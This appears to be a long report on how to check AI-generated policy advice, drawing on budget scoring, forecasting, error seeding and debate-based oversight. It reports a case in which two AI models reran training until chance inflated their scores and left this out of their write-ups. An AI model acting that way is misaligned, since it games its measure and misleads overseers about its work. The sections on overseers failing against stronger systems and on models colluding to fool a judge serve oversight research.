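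People still have to check that the statement in Lean is the one they care about. Bill Gasarch warns in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that Lean might otherwise verify the wrong theorem. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider confirmed that OpenAI's Lean statement was correct, though its bound is weaker than the paper's. He also worked out that the algorithm tries every combination on any problem small enough to fit in a computer's memory. The theorem is true, but someone who knew only that Lean had confirmed it might wrongly expect a faster way to solve real problems.

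Policy advice has no equivalent of Lean. To prove that the housing reform saves $2 billion, someone would have to state formally who is eligible, how many families will claim and how landlords will set rents. The ministry's proposal specifies who is eligible, but the rest depends on how people behave. If the ministry wrote its 80% claim rate into the proof as a premise, a proof checker could confirm only that the saving follows from that premise.

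Writing a claim formally can be hard even in mathematics. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow describes a step that he had left out of an earlier explanation because it was so obvious, yet it is very complicated to state and prove in Lean. Better AI is already making this easier, but it won't remove the need for premises about how families and landlords behave.

Some policy claims are still easier to check than to produce. If the AI system has found a cheaper way to repair the existing subsidy, it can supply the design and an estimator can calculate its cost. If it concludes that no cheaper repair exists, the checkers would have to search for one themselves, and a failed search would be only weak evidence for the claim.

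The lack of a checker may also affect how good the advice is. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that agents have made progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, but that these tasks cover only a narrow part of research. A system's record in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to how well it can design a housing policy.

### Sorting the claims

A scrutiny body can start by splitting the advice into statements that could each be true or false. It then asks whether each statement follows from the proposal's rules, could be recomputed from existing records, or will be settled by a later event or statistic. If none of these applies, nobody can test the statement directly.

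| Kind of claim | Example from the housing proposal | Best available check |
|---|---|---|
| Formally provable | Under the payment formula, no family ends up poorer by earning more | A computer-checked proof |
| Reproducible from data | 2.5 million families are eligible | Rerunning the calculation from the original records |
| Forecast that will resolve | 80% of eligible families will claim within two years | Repeated and reworded questions now, and a scored track record later |
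| Untestable | The transfer is fairer | Checking the facts behind it, with the value judgement left to politicians |

Some parts of AI policy advice are easy to check. A scoring body can rerun every calculation that the ministry supplies as code, and look up every study the advice cites to see whether it exists and supports the figure attributed to it. Fourie and colleagues recommend treating anything a language model produces as unverified until someone has compared it with the original sources.

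The claim that the transfer would house 40,000 more families belongs to more than one row of the table. Suppose the ministry counts a family as housed if it has a home with a lease of at least a year, and the claim compares the number housed on 1 January 2030 under the transfer with the number if the ministry had kept the subsidy. The number housed today is reproducible from data, if the records are good. The number housed in 2030 under the transfer is a forecast that will resolve. But the 40,000 is the difference between the two 2030 numbers, and nobody will ever observe the one under the subsidy.

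Budget offices face the same problem when they evaluate their old scores. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that this problem also prevents anyone from using prediction accuracy to validate simulations in which AI models play the people a policy would affect.

The ministry could solve part of the problem with a trial. It could draw lots among families who apply, give half of them the transfer and keep the rest on the subsidy. In the earlier example, 2 million families would get the transfer, so 40,000 more families with secure homes would be an increase of two percentage points. If the share with a secure home rose from 90% to 92%, a trial would need about 3,200 families in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

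A programme costing almost $20 billion a year can afford a trial that size, but the trial would miss any effect on rents. Giving 3,200 families across the country more cash won't lead landlords to raise rents throughout a city, though giving it to 2 million families might. To test for that, the ministry would have to switch whole towns to the transfer and compare them with similar towns that kept the subsidy.

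### Asking the system again

While it waits for results, a body can test whether the AI system gives stable answers. It could ask for the claim rate ten times in different words, including once on behalf of a minister who wants savings and once on behalf of one who wants to keep the subsidy. If the answers ranged from 78% to 83%, the reform's estimated effect would range from saving about $7 billion to losing more than $5 billion. The ministry would then have no grounds for reporting a saving of $2 billion.

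Strong models still fail tests of consistency. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into sets of four related questions. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and related questions, their average fell to 85.8%.

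Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Models are therefore probably more reliable on an ordinary page of text. But a policy document contains many claims. If it contained 30, each with an independent 97% chance of being right, there would be only a 40% chance that all 30 were right.

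Consistent answers don't prove that a system is right. A system that learned the claim rate from one flawed study may give the same wrong figure every time.

### Scoring a track record

A scoring body can judge a system without following its reasoning by comparing its forecasts with what happens. Suppose the system gives an 80% probability that at least three quarters of eligible families will claim a transfer payment within two years. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This forecast would score 0.04 if the event happened and 0.64 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. One score means little, but the average over many forecasts shows whether the system's probabilities are informative.

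The body also needs a simple rule to compare the system with. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, had language models predict whether 99 bills had passed. They scored the predictions by balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of passed and failed bills identified correctly. A model that read the text of each bill scored 0.80, while a rule based only on whether the bill was a US federal one scored 0.86. The model scored 0.89 when it also had a record of earlier events.

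Another arrangement combined several models and reached 0.96. But it relied on models trained after 64% of the bills, so their training data may have included the results. Le and colleagues therefore don't treat these scores as a fully controlled test of forecasting. They mainly used models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may easily beat the simple rule. Still, 0.80 would have looked like a good result without the rule as a comparison.

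To avoid such leaks, a scrutiny body should record forecasts before ministers decide, and score the forecasts itself. Luo and colleagues argue that whoever commissions a simulation shouldn't control its validation, especially if they have an interest in the result. Likewise, a ministry shouldn't control the validation when its AI system has forecast that the ministry's own reform will work.

Even a careful record of a system's forecasts will have gaps. If ministers reject a proposal, its forecast can't be tested, so the record covers only the policies they adopted. Ten-year forecasts can't be tested soon enough to be useful. The body could ask for forecasts of early results as well, such as how many families apply in the first six months, but a system that predicts applications well might still be wrong about rents in year eight.

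### Measuring what reviewers miss

A scoring body can plant errors to estimate how many its reviewers miss. Software engineers call this error seeding. Someone outside the review team inserts the errors into a copy of the AI system's advice and keeps a list of them. The reviewers know that the copy may contain planted errors, but not how many or where.

Suppose the organiser plants 20 errors and the reviewers find 14 of them, along with 6 real errors that the AI system made. Their detection rate for planted errors is 70%, though with so few errors the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 48% to 86%. If they detect real errors at the same rate, the document probably contained about 9 (6 divided by 0.7), so about 3 remain. Across the confidence interval, the estimated total ranges from about 7 to just over 12.

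The estimate is accurate only if the real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones, which is doubtful when the adviser is more capable than the reviewers. The organiser can plant only errors that somebody has thought of, and the system may have removed the obvious mistakes from its draft, leaving unusually subtle ones. If reviewers found only 30% of those, their 6 finds would imply about 20 real errors, with 14 still in the document. The organiser could not detect this from the planted errors, because the reviewers would still have found 70% of them.

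Using several kinds of planted error helps somewhat. If the 20 planted errors were 10 slips in arithmetic and 10 doubtful assumptions, the reviewers might find 9 of the slips and 5 of the assumptions. If 1 of their 6 real finds was a slip and 5 were assumptions, the estimated total would rise from about 9 to about 11, because most of the real finds were assumptions and the reviewers missed half of the planted ones. The organiser could also reuse mistakes that went unnoticed for years in old costings, or have a strong AI system write errors designed to escape notice. These would make the test harder, but nobody could be sure that they were as hard to find as the adviser's own mistakes.

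The body should also count false alarms, because reviewers could find all 20 planted errors by objecting to every paragraph, which would make their reviews useless.

### Giving reviewers AI assistants

Reviewers could use AI systems to help find errors. Scalable oversight is the study of how a less capable judge, human or machine, can supervise a more capable system. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several methods, including self-critique, in which a model looks for flaws in its own work, and debate between AI systems.

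Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether a critic helps a weaker AI judge assess a stronger model's solutions. The stronger model proposed solutions to 976 programming problems or 120 logic puzzles, and the judge labeled each solution right or wrong. In the comparison condition, the judge saw only the proposer's arguments for its own solution. In the debate condition, a critic also studied the solution and argued that it was right or wrong.

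The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 in three of five pairs of models, and made no significant difference in the other two. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. The size of the gap in ability did not explain which pairs benefited. Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5% of the logic puzzles on its own, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5%. The critic still raised the judge's score by 14 points. Two OpenAI models with more similar abilities, which could solve 68% and 59% of the programming problems, showed no significant gain.

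Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, judges checked much less for themselves once they had a critic. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a scrutiny body could easily test both conditions with planted errors before it bought a tool.

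One critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Le and colleagues found something similar when AI agents debated the effects of policies. After 20 rounds, the agents had changed only 4% of their initial answers, and their forecasts were no more accurate. A scoring body could therefore save money by paying for one good critique of each document.

These experiments used AI judges and problems with known answers. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. They leave open whether debate would also help where no program can verify the answer, as is the case for most policy forecasts.

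Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had models of different strengths play games in which one side tries to defeat the other's oversight, and gave each model an Elo rating, the scale used for chess players. A player who is *d* points behind has this chance of winning:

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

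An overseer who is as good at the game itself as the other side therefore wins half the time. The chance falls to 24% when the overseer is 200 points behind, and to 9% when it is 400 points behind.

Debate favoured the overseer more than this suggests. Two AI debaters argued for different sides and a judge chose between them. More capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge, so a 400-point gap in general ability led to a smaller gap in the game. Engels and colleagues calculated a success rate of 51.7% for debate at that gap, compared with 9% to 14% in three other games. But a judge who guessed would be right half the time, so 51.7% offers little assurance. The rate fell further when the overseen system was stronger.

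The calculation also allowed for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. The capability gap is smaller at each step, but every step has to work. If each of three steps succeeded 90% of the time, the whole chain would succeed only 73% of the time.

A scrutiny body may not know how much more capable the system is than its checkers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organisation that specialises in measuring AI capabilities, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

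Debate also depends on the two sides disagreeing. Engels and colleagues point out that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. Honest systems can also mislead the judge if they share a mistake. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) assumes in its mathematical model that a judge almost always accepts an answer on which both advisers agree, so the judge would usually miss a shared error.

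### True sentences that mislead

A document can mislead readers through what it omits even if every claim in it passes a check. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which two models tried to invent an AI training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access, and neither had seen the published method. After an adjustment for speed, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Claude Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

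Both models reported better results than this. When they failed to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score. Their logs show that both had recognised that this would inflate their results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups also described their methods in detail while barely acknowledging the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, but that a person would have to check all the research carefully.

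An AI system that reports only the most favourable of many estimates misleads its readers, as a ministry would by doing the same, and rerunning the reported calculation would not reveal the others. The scoring body could require each document to list every calculation the system made, and check the lists against the system's logs for a random sample of documents. An incomplete list would give the body good reason to distrust the whole document.

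### AI tools inside scrutiny bodies

Scrutiny bodies have begun to use AI. The UK's Regulatory Policy Committee tried AI tools in 2025. They worked well for searching its past opinions, where staff could easily check the output, but poorly for judging assumptions.

The sorting of claims suggests other jobs for such tools, including rerunning calculations, comparing citations with the original studies, asking the ministry's system the same question in a hundred forms, and looking for a cheaper design that the ministry had missed. Staff could confirm most of the findings without being as capable as the tools. An assistant's opinion that a claim rate of 80% is reasonable would be harder to confirm, because staff would have to check it in the same way as the ministry's advice.

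Before relying on a tool, a scoring body should test it on its own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) did this at Epoch AI in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They gave models regular staff tasks, such as planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A budget office could similarly grade a tool on bills it has already costed, as long as the published estimates weren't in the tool's training data.

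The body needs to compare how reviewers perform with the assistant and without it. If reviewers found 14 of 20 planted errors on their own and 17 of 20 with the assistant, the difference could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 85%, the body would need about 120 planted errors in each condition. It would have to spread them over many documents and repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model.

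## Using several scorekeepers instead of one

A scrutiny body that can't tell whether an estimate is right can compare it with other estimates. The United States has a lot of experience with such comparisons because several private groups estimate how large bills would affect the budget and publish their results alongside CBO's. A body that checks AI policy advice could put the same question to several models. Such comparisons help only if the estimators answer the same question and don't all make the same mistakes.

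### The private scorekeepers

The Penn Wharton Budget Model and the Budget Lab at Yale are university research groups. The Tax Policy Center is a joint project of two Washington think tanks, the Urban Institute and the Brookings Institution. The center calculates taxes for a large sample of households, then separately estimates the effects on the economy. The Tax Foundation is a think tank with its own model of how taxes affect work, investment and output. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB) mostly reworks figures from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), for example to add interest or change the period covered.

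None of the five is a government office. Universities, foundations and other private donors pay for their work. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation, which campaigns on the national debt, has long supported CRFB, and the Tax Foundation accepts money from companies. Donors can have influence without dictating results, by supporting a group whose model already tends to favour their side.

The scorekeepers also have opinions about policy. Natasha Sarin, the Yale group's president, called the 2025 tax and spending law "Robinhood in reverse", according to New India Abroad. In *Will the Big Beautiful Bill Lead to an Economic Boom*, the Tax Foundation's chief economist, McBride, urged Congress to permanently allow companies to deduct the full cost of investments immediately. Their estimates may still be good, but readers have reason to check whether the assumptions favour the same side as the opinions.

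The UK's best-known equivalent is the Institute for Fiscal Studies, founded in 1969. Much of its funding comes from the Economic and Social Research Council, a public body that pays for academic research. The institute has its own model of taxes and benefits, but usually starts from the OBR's forecast. In September 2022 it couldn't, because the government announced large tax cuts without publishing an OBR forecast. Within three weeks, the institute used economic forecasts from the bank Citi to estimate that the government would need £62 billion a year in tax rises or spending cuts by 2026-27 to stop debt rising as a share of GDP. The OBR's forecast came out in November.

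### Comparing estimates of the 2025 law

The table below covers the law as enacted and fiscal years 2025 to 2034. Positive numbers are deficit increases in trillions of dollars. Most of the figures come from a comparison by Brookings (2026), which is a Tax Policy Center paper. The last two rows come from the White House's *The Economic and Fiscal Benefits of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2026). CRFB has no row because it uses CBO's estimates.

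| Estimator | Baseline | Conventional, before interest | Dynamic, before interest | Dynamic, with interest | Effect on GDP in 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | Current law | 3.4 | 3.1 | 4.2 | +0.7% |
| Penn Wharton | Current law | 3.2 | 3.6 | – | −0.3% |
| Yale | Current law | 3.1 | – | – | −0.2% |
| Tax Foundation | Current law | 4.1 | 3.3 | 4.1 | +0.7% (long run) |
| Tax Policy Center | Current law | 3.4 (CBO's figure) | 3.1 | 4.2 | +0.5% |
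| White House | Current law | 3.4 (CBO's figure) | 1.6 | – | +2.4% to +2.7% |
| White House | Current policy | −0.4 | −2.1 | – | No separate estimate |

The two White House rows differ by $3.8 trillion only because of the baseline, which changes the question they answer.

The current-policy row also mistakenly includes the benefits of extending the tax cuts but not the cost. The White House subtracts the same $1.8 trillion for economic growth on both baselines, although its economists estimated that growth against a baseline in which the tax cuts expire. If the tax cuts continue in the baseline, extending them costs nothing, but most of the growth they cause is already in the baseline too.

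Even the name of a baseline can be confusing. Brookings also reports "current policy" estimates, but uses the term for a scenario in which Congress extends the new law's own temporary tax cuts. In that scenario, deficits rise by $4.2 trillion before interest, on CBO's figures. Someone looking up the law's cost under "current policy" could find either an increase of $4.2 trillion or a saving of $0.4 trillion.

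The White House then added the effects of deregulation, further spending cuts and tariffs. With all of these included, it estimated that deficits would fall by $7.8 trillion against current law and $11.5 trillion against current policy. Those figures cover the administration's whole economic programme, so they can't be compared with anyone else's estimate of this law.

Estimates from before July 2025 usually cover an earlier version of the bill. Penn Wharton expected the House version to raise GDP by 0.4% in 2034, but expects the enacted law to lower it by 0.3%. CRFB's *CEA's Fantastical Economic Assumptions* lists eight estimates in one table, although those from the White House and the Tax Foundation are for the Senate version and the rest are for the House version. The notes include this, but a reader who copied only the numbers would miss it.

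When estimates use the same law, period and baseline, they differ because of their assumptions and methods. The Tax Foundation's conventional estimate is $0.7 trillion above CBO's. Almost all of that gap comes from the Tax Foundation's higher estimate of lost tax revenue, since it took its spending figures from CBO.

The dynamic estimates differ more. In the Tax Foundation's model, government borrowing doesn't raise interest rates or crowd out private investment, so growth reduces the law's cost by $0.8 trillion. The Yale and Penn Wharton models include crowding out, which gets worse as debt accumulates. Yale projects that the law will make the economy 3.3% smaller by 2054, and Penn Wharton projects 4.6% smaller, while the Tax Foundation projects that it will be 0.7% larger.

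Penn Wharton is unusual in finding that economic effects increase the law's cost even before interest, by $420 billion. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *President Trump-Signed Reconciliation Bill (OBBBA)* (2025) gives two main reasons. Some people work less so that they still qualify for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. High earners also work slightly less because the tax cuts leave them better off, while low earners work more but pay lower tax rates on the extra income. The group's GDP projections also assume that a future government will introduce a value-added tax to prevent a financial collapse, which few readers of only the headline figure would guess.

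The White House's economists expected GDP to be 4.6% to 4.9% higher after four years. The largest short-term increase among the estimates Brookings collected was 1.2%. McBride traces about half of the White House's projected short-term growth to a surge in consumer spending, which he says its economists overstated by ignoring some of the bill's tax increases and all of its spending cuts. His criticism is more convincing because his organisation's model is among the most favourable to tax cuts.

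### Why averaging helps less than it seems to

In Fox Business' *Inside the CBO score that became ammo for both sides*, Richard Stern of the conservative Heritage Foundation compared the scorekeepers' models to cars of the same make with slightly different trim. He also suggested that averaging their estimates could be useful. But the more similar the models are, the less an average adds.

The scorekeepers share many inputs. Penn Wharton made its own estimates for three of the ten Senate committees' parts of the law and used CBO's for the other seven. The Tax Policy Center started from CBO's conventional score. If CBO had misjudged the savings from the law's spending cuts, several of the private estimates would contain at least part of the same error.

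A formula shows how much this matters. Suppose that *n* estimators have errors with the same variance *s*², so that *s* is the size of a typical error. The correlation between any two estimators' errors is *r*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the average of the estimates is then:

*s*² × (1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × *r*)

The 1/*n* part shrinks as more estimators join, because their separate errors tend to cancel, but the part with *r* doesn't cancel. With five estimates, the standard error (the typical error of the average) falls to 0.45*s* if *r* is 0, but only to 0.82*s* if *r* is 0.6. A thousand estimates at the same correlation would only reduce it to 0.77*s*.

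Correlated errors also make estimators look more reliable than they are. With a correlation of 0.6, the standard deviation of the five estimates would be only about 0.63*s*, which is smaller than the typical error of their average, so a reader who treated the range of estimates as the margin of error would be overconfident.

In the housing example, suppose each estimate of the saving is typically wrong by $10 billion. An average of five would typically be wrong by about $8 billion if *r* were 0.6, and by about $4.5 billion if the errors were independent. Neither average is accurate enough to confirm a saving of $2 billion.

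Averaging also makes no sense when the estimates measure different things. The White House's two conventional figures average to a deficit increase of $1.5 trillion, which isn't the law's cost against any baseline.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Researchers can't measure the errors in estimates of the 2025 law directly, but they can test AI models on questions with known answers.

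*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer would attract people too, but policy questions also have tempting wrong answers.

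Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula above, *n* correlated estimates are worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent ones, so the nine models were worth about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent models of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. However, the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and people often disagreed, so some of the models' errors may have been reasonable readings.

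Forecasts are closer to policy advice. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast 568 events whose outcomes were known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 he cites for human forecasters. The method exaggerates how much the models have in common, because it subtracts the same outcome from every forecast of an event. If two forecasters knew nothing and always answered close to 50%, both would miss each outcome by about 50 percentage points in the same direction, so their errors would be almost perfectly correlated.

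Some pairs of models fail differently. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of a Claude model and a Gemini model had a correlation of only 0.12 across 62 tasks, while the correlation among a group of weaker models averaged 0.90. A scrutiny body should therefore measure the correlation for its own models and tasks rather than assume one from the literature.

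A common precaution is to check a model with one from another developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this with 15 models whose weights are public in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They read each model's judgment of a claim from its internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly.

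Their formula explains why. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *r*, both accept the same false claim at this rate:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose the ministry's system and the checker each accept 20 of 100 false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same 4 claims. With a correlation of 0.4, both accept about 10 of the same claims, so the checker misses half of the system's errors. Reducing the correlation to 0.3 lowers the number of shared errors to about 9. If the correlation stays at 0.4 but the checker accepts only 10 false claims, the number falls to about 7. The body should therefore choose its checker mainly for accuracy, and treat a different supplier as a smaller advantage.

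If the ministry's system is more capable than the checker, the checker will also raise false alarms. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges underrated stronger models, because a judge that gets a question wrong marks the right answer as an error. The judges also overrated weaker models, because they accepted mistakes they would have made themselves.

Investigating where models disagree is more useful than taking a majority vote. In the Colombian test, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Staff who investigated the disagreements might find many of the correct answers that the vote missed, at least where they could check them against a statute or a dataset.

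The body could also vary the evidence instead of the model. If the ministry's system relied on a study of benefit claims, an estimate based on a pilot programme would probably have different errors. Agreement between the two would be stronger evidence than agreement between two models that used the same study.

### One official referee or several

Competing scorekeepers make it easier to notice assumptions. The Tax Foundation states that its model omits crowding out, but few readers would realise how much this matters without the Yale and Penn Wharton results to compare it with. Having several scorekeepers also limits the damage when one makes a mistake. Watson, Li and colleagues, in *One Big Beautiful Bill Act Tax Policies*, report that the Tax Foundation lowered its estimate of the law's long-run effect on GDP from 1.2% to 0.7% after finding an error in how its model handled housing. Page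 (2025), in *The 2025 Budget Reconciliation Act Will Increase Debt*, corrected the Tax Policy Center's estimate of the added debt from $4.5 trillion to $4.2 trillion. Neither correction changed the official score.

A government would also find it harder to control several organisations than one. It can ignore its official forecaster, as the British government did in 2022, but it can't stop an outside institute from publishing. It can still attack the institute's reputation. CBS News reported that the White House responded to Penn Wharton's analysis by dismissing critics of the 2025 bill as "so-called 'experts'".

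But many estimates also make it easier for politicians to find a convenient one. The White House's *The One Big Beautiful Bill Slashes Deficits, National Debt* (June 2025) said an "accurate budget score" would show deficits falling by $755 billion on one baseline and $4.5 trillion on the other. Both figures included growth from the president's policies as a whole. CRFB describes the administration's estimate of the law's economic effects as far outside the mainstream. But a voter who sees one number from the White House and another from a think tank may conclude that experts disagree.

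Legislatures also need a single number to apply their own rules, because a range of estimates can't determine whether a bill exceeds a deficit limit like the one in the Senate's budget plan. An average of private estimates could, but someone would have to decide which groups to include, and a party could change the result by setting up a new think tank.

The private scorekeepers also depend on the official one. Without CBO's baseline and its estimates for smaller provisions, each group would have to produce its own or leave out parts of the bill, and their results would be much harder to compare. Several private scorekeepers therefore work best alongside an official one, roughly as the Institute for Fiscal Studies works alongside the OBR.

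For AI policy advice, the official body could ask universities, think tanks and other AI models for their own estimates, all using its standard baseline and period. Only the official figure would count under the legislature's rules, but the body would have to explain any large gap between it and the others. If an outside group estimated that the housing transfer would raise rents by 5% and the official figure assumed no increase, legislators would know to ask about that assumption.

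## Separating what can be scored from what cannot

More estimates can help test the housing ministry's claim of a $2 billion saving, but not its claim that the reform is fairer. Budget offices can score a bill because its effects can be measured in a common unit, its text defines what it does, and it usually has an agreed baseline and a fixed period. The offices also have long experience with similar measures and can later compare some of their forecasts with outcomes. Only some claims in AI policy advice meet these conditions.

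### The conditions that make scoring possible

A budget score measures everything in money, but policy advice often affects things with no agreed price. Suppose an AI system recommends that police scan faces in railway stations, arguing that the reduction in crime would outweigh the loss of privacy. An estimator could put a price on the cameras, and perhaps on the crimes, but hardly on the privacy. Under *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to assessing public spending, officials express effects in money where they can and describe the rest separately. They can also calculate a switching value, the value at which their conclusion would change. If the cameras brought £30 million a year in net benefits before counting the loss of privacy, and scanned 10 million people (invented figures), the scheme would be worthwhile only if the average person's loss of privacy was worth less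 than £3 a year. An estimator can calculate that threshold and leave politicians to judge whether the loss of privacy exceeds it.

Scoring also needs a defined proposal. The UK government's *Budget 2025 Policy Costings* (2025) includes a surcharge on owners of homes in England worth over £2 million, starting on 1 April 2028. If an AI system only advises a health minister to put prevention first, an estimator has nothing to cost. The system could write a full specification within minutes, but as with the housing transfer, the scoring body should score that specification only once the minister has adopted it.

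Congress couldn't agree on a baseline in 2025 even for taxes it had collected for years. Agreeing on one is harder when an AI system recommends closing schools in an epidemic. The number of infections without closures depends on how many parents would keep their children at home anyway, so much of the disagreement is about the baseline. The scoring body could publish results against two baselines, which would at least show ministers how much of the estimated benefit depends on that assumption.

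CBO's ten-year period suits taxes and benefits that start soon, but not a sea wall, which costs most in the first few years and may protect a town for a century. The body could use a longer period for such projects, but would then have to decide how much a benefit in 50 years is worth today.

A very capable system may fail to meet the experience condition more often than the others, because it can search through thousands of designs and recommend one that no country has tried. The UK government tells officials to adjust for optimism by using the average error in past forecasts for similar proposals. If earlier cash transfers had cost 10% more than forecast, the housing transfer would cost about $218 billion instead of $198 billion, and the saving would become a loss of $18 billion. This adjustment works well when the earlier transfers resemble the new one, but it becomes less informative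 as the resemblance weakens.

Some observable outcomes give little evidence about which forecast was better. Suppose a system puts the chance of a river flooding at 1% a year, and a critic puts it at 3%. A decade without a flood has a 90% chance if the system is right and a 74% chance if the critic is right, so it barely helps to decide between them. The scoring body could instead pool forecasts for 200 similar rivers. It would then expect about 20 floods in ten years if the yearly chance is 1%, and about 60 if it is 3%.

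The comparison with budget scoring therefore works for individual claims but not for whole recommendations.

### Value choices in ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Budget and regulatory analysts already make value choices, and discounting is the clearest example. Economists count a future benefit as worth less than the same benefit now. A benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years has this value today, where *r* is the discount rate:

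*B* / (1 + *r*)^*t*

At a discount rate of 3%, $1 billion in 50 years is worth about $228 million today, compared with about $34 million at 7%. A $100 million sea wall that would prevent $1 billion of damage in 50 years therefore passes a cost-benefit test at 3% and fails at 7%, even though both calculations use the same flood forecast.

According to the National Law Review, US guidance from 2003 told regulators to use both rates. *Circular A-4* (2025), an article about the guidance, explains that the 7% rate represented the return on capital. The gap between the rates therefore partly reflects what else the money could earn, not just how much people care about the future. In 2023 the White House budget office moved to a rate of 2%, at which the $1 billion is worth $372 million. The next administration rescinded the 2023 guidance in January 2025, according to Cordes (2026). After an executive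 order brought back the 2003 guidance, the US Environmental Protection Agency told its staff to use an updated rate, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. So an election can change the calculated value of cleaner air without any new evidence about pollution.

Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, set out how facts and values combine in the UK rate. They start from this formula for a risk-free rate:

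*r* = *δ* + *μg* + *R*

Here *g* is a forecast of growth in consumption per person, and *R* adjusts for rare disasters. The value judgements are mostly in the other two terms. *δ* is how much less a benefit counts each year only because it comes later, and some economists argue it should be zero. *μ* measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer, which matters because future generations will probably be richer.

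Freeman and Groom's recommended values give 0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5%, or 1.875%. After considering other evidence, such as bond yields, they settled on 2%, then added 1% for the risk of a typical project. The University of York (2026) reports that the government accepted the resulting 3% as its new headline rate, down from 3.5%. But according to the review, *δ* could plausibly be either 0 or 0.5%, and *μ* anywhere from 1 to 1.5. With the other terms unchanged, those ranges allow a final rate between 2% and 3.25%, so $1 billion in 50 years could be worth anything from $372 million to $202 million today.

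Distributional weights raise a similar issue about people who are alive at the same time. An extra £1,000 usually matters more to a poor household than to a rich one. The February 2026 edition of the Green Book gives this weight to each pound that a group gains or loses, after adjusting incomes for household size:

(national median income / group's median income)^1.3

A household with half the median income gets a weight of 2.46, and one with twice the median gets 0.41. If a policy takes £1,000 from the richer household and gives it to the poorer one, the unweighted gain is zero and the weighted gain is about £2,060. A higher exponent favours poorer people more strongly. With an exponent of 1, the poorer household's weight would be 2, and with 1.5 it would be 2.83. Freeman and Groom consider exponents from 1 to 1.5 plausible and recommend 1.25.

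Some economists would rather leave the weights out. The 2023 US guidance included them, though Viscusi, who reviewed the draft, wanted them removed because they would change the role of cost-benefit analysis. Leaving them out is also a value choice, since it treats a pound as worth the same to everyone. Blomquist, another reviewer, suggested the reasonable compromise of publishing weighted results only as a supplement, because a combined number can hide a policy's effects on both efficiency and distribution. The UK guidance similarly requires officials to show weighted and unweighted results side by side.

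### Values in AI policy judgements

An official can look up the discount rate in a manual, but an AI system may apply values that its answer doesn't mention. Researchers have looked for these values by giving models policy choices and varying the details.

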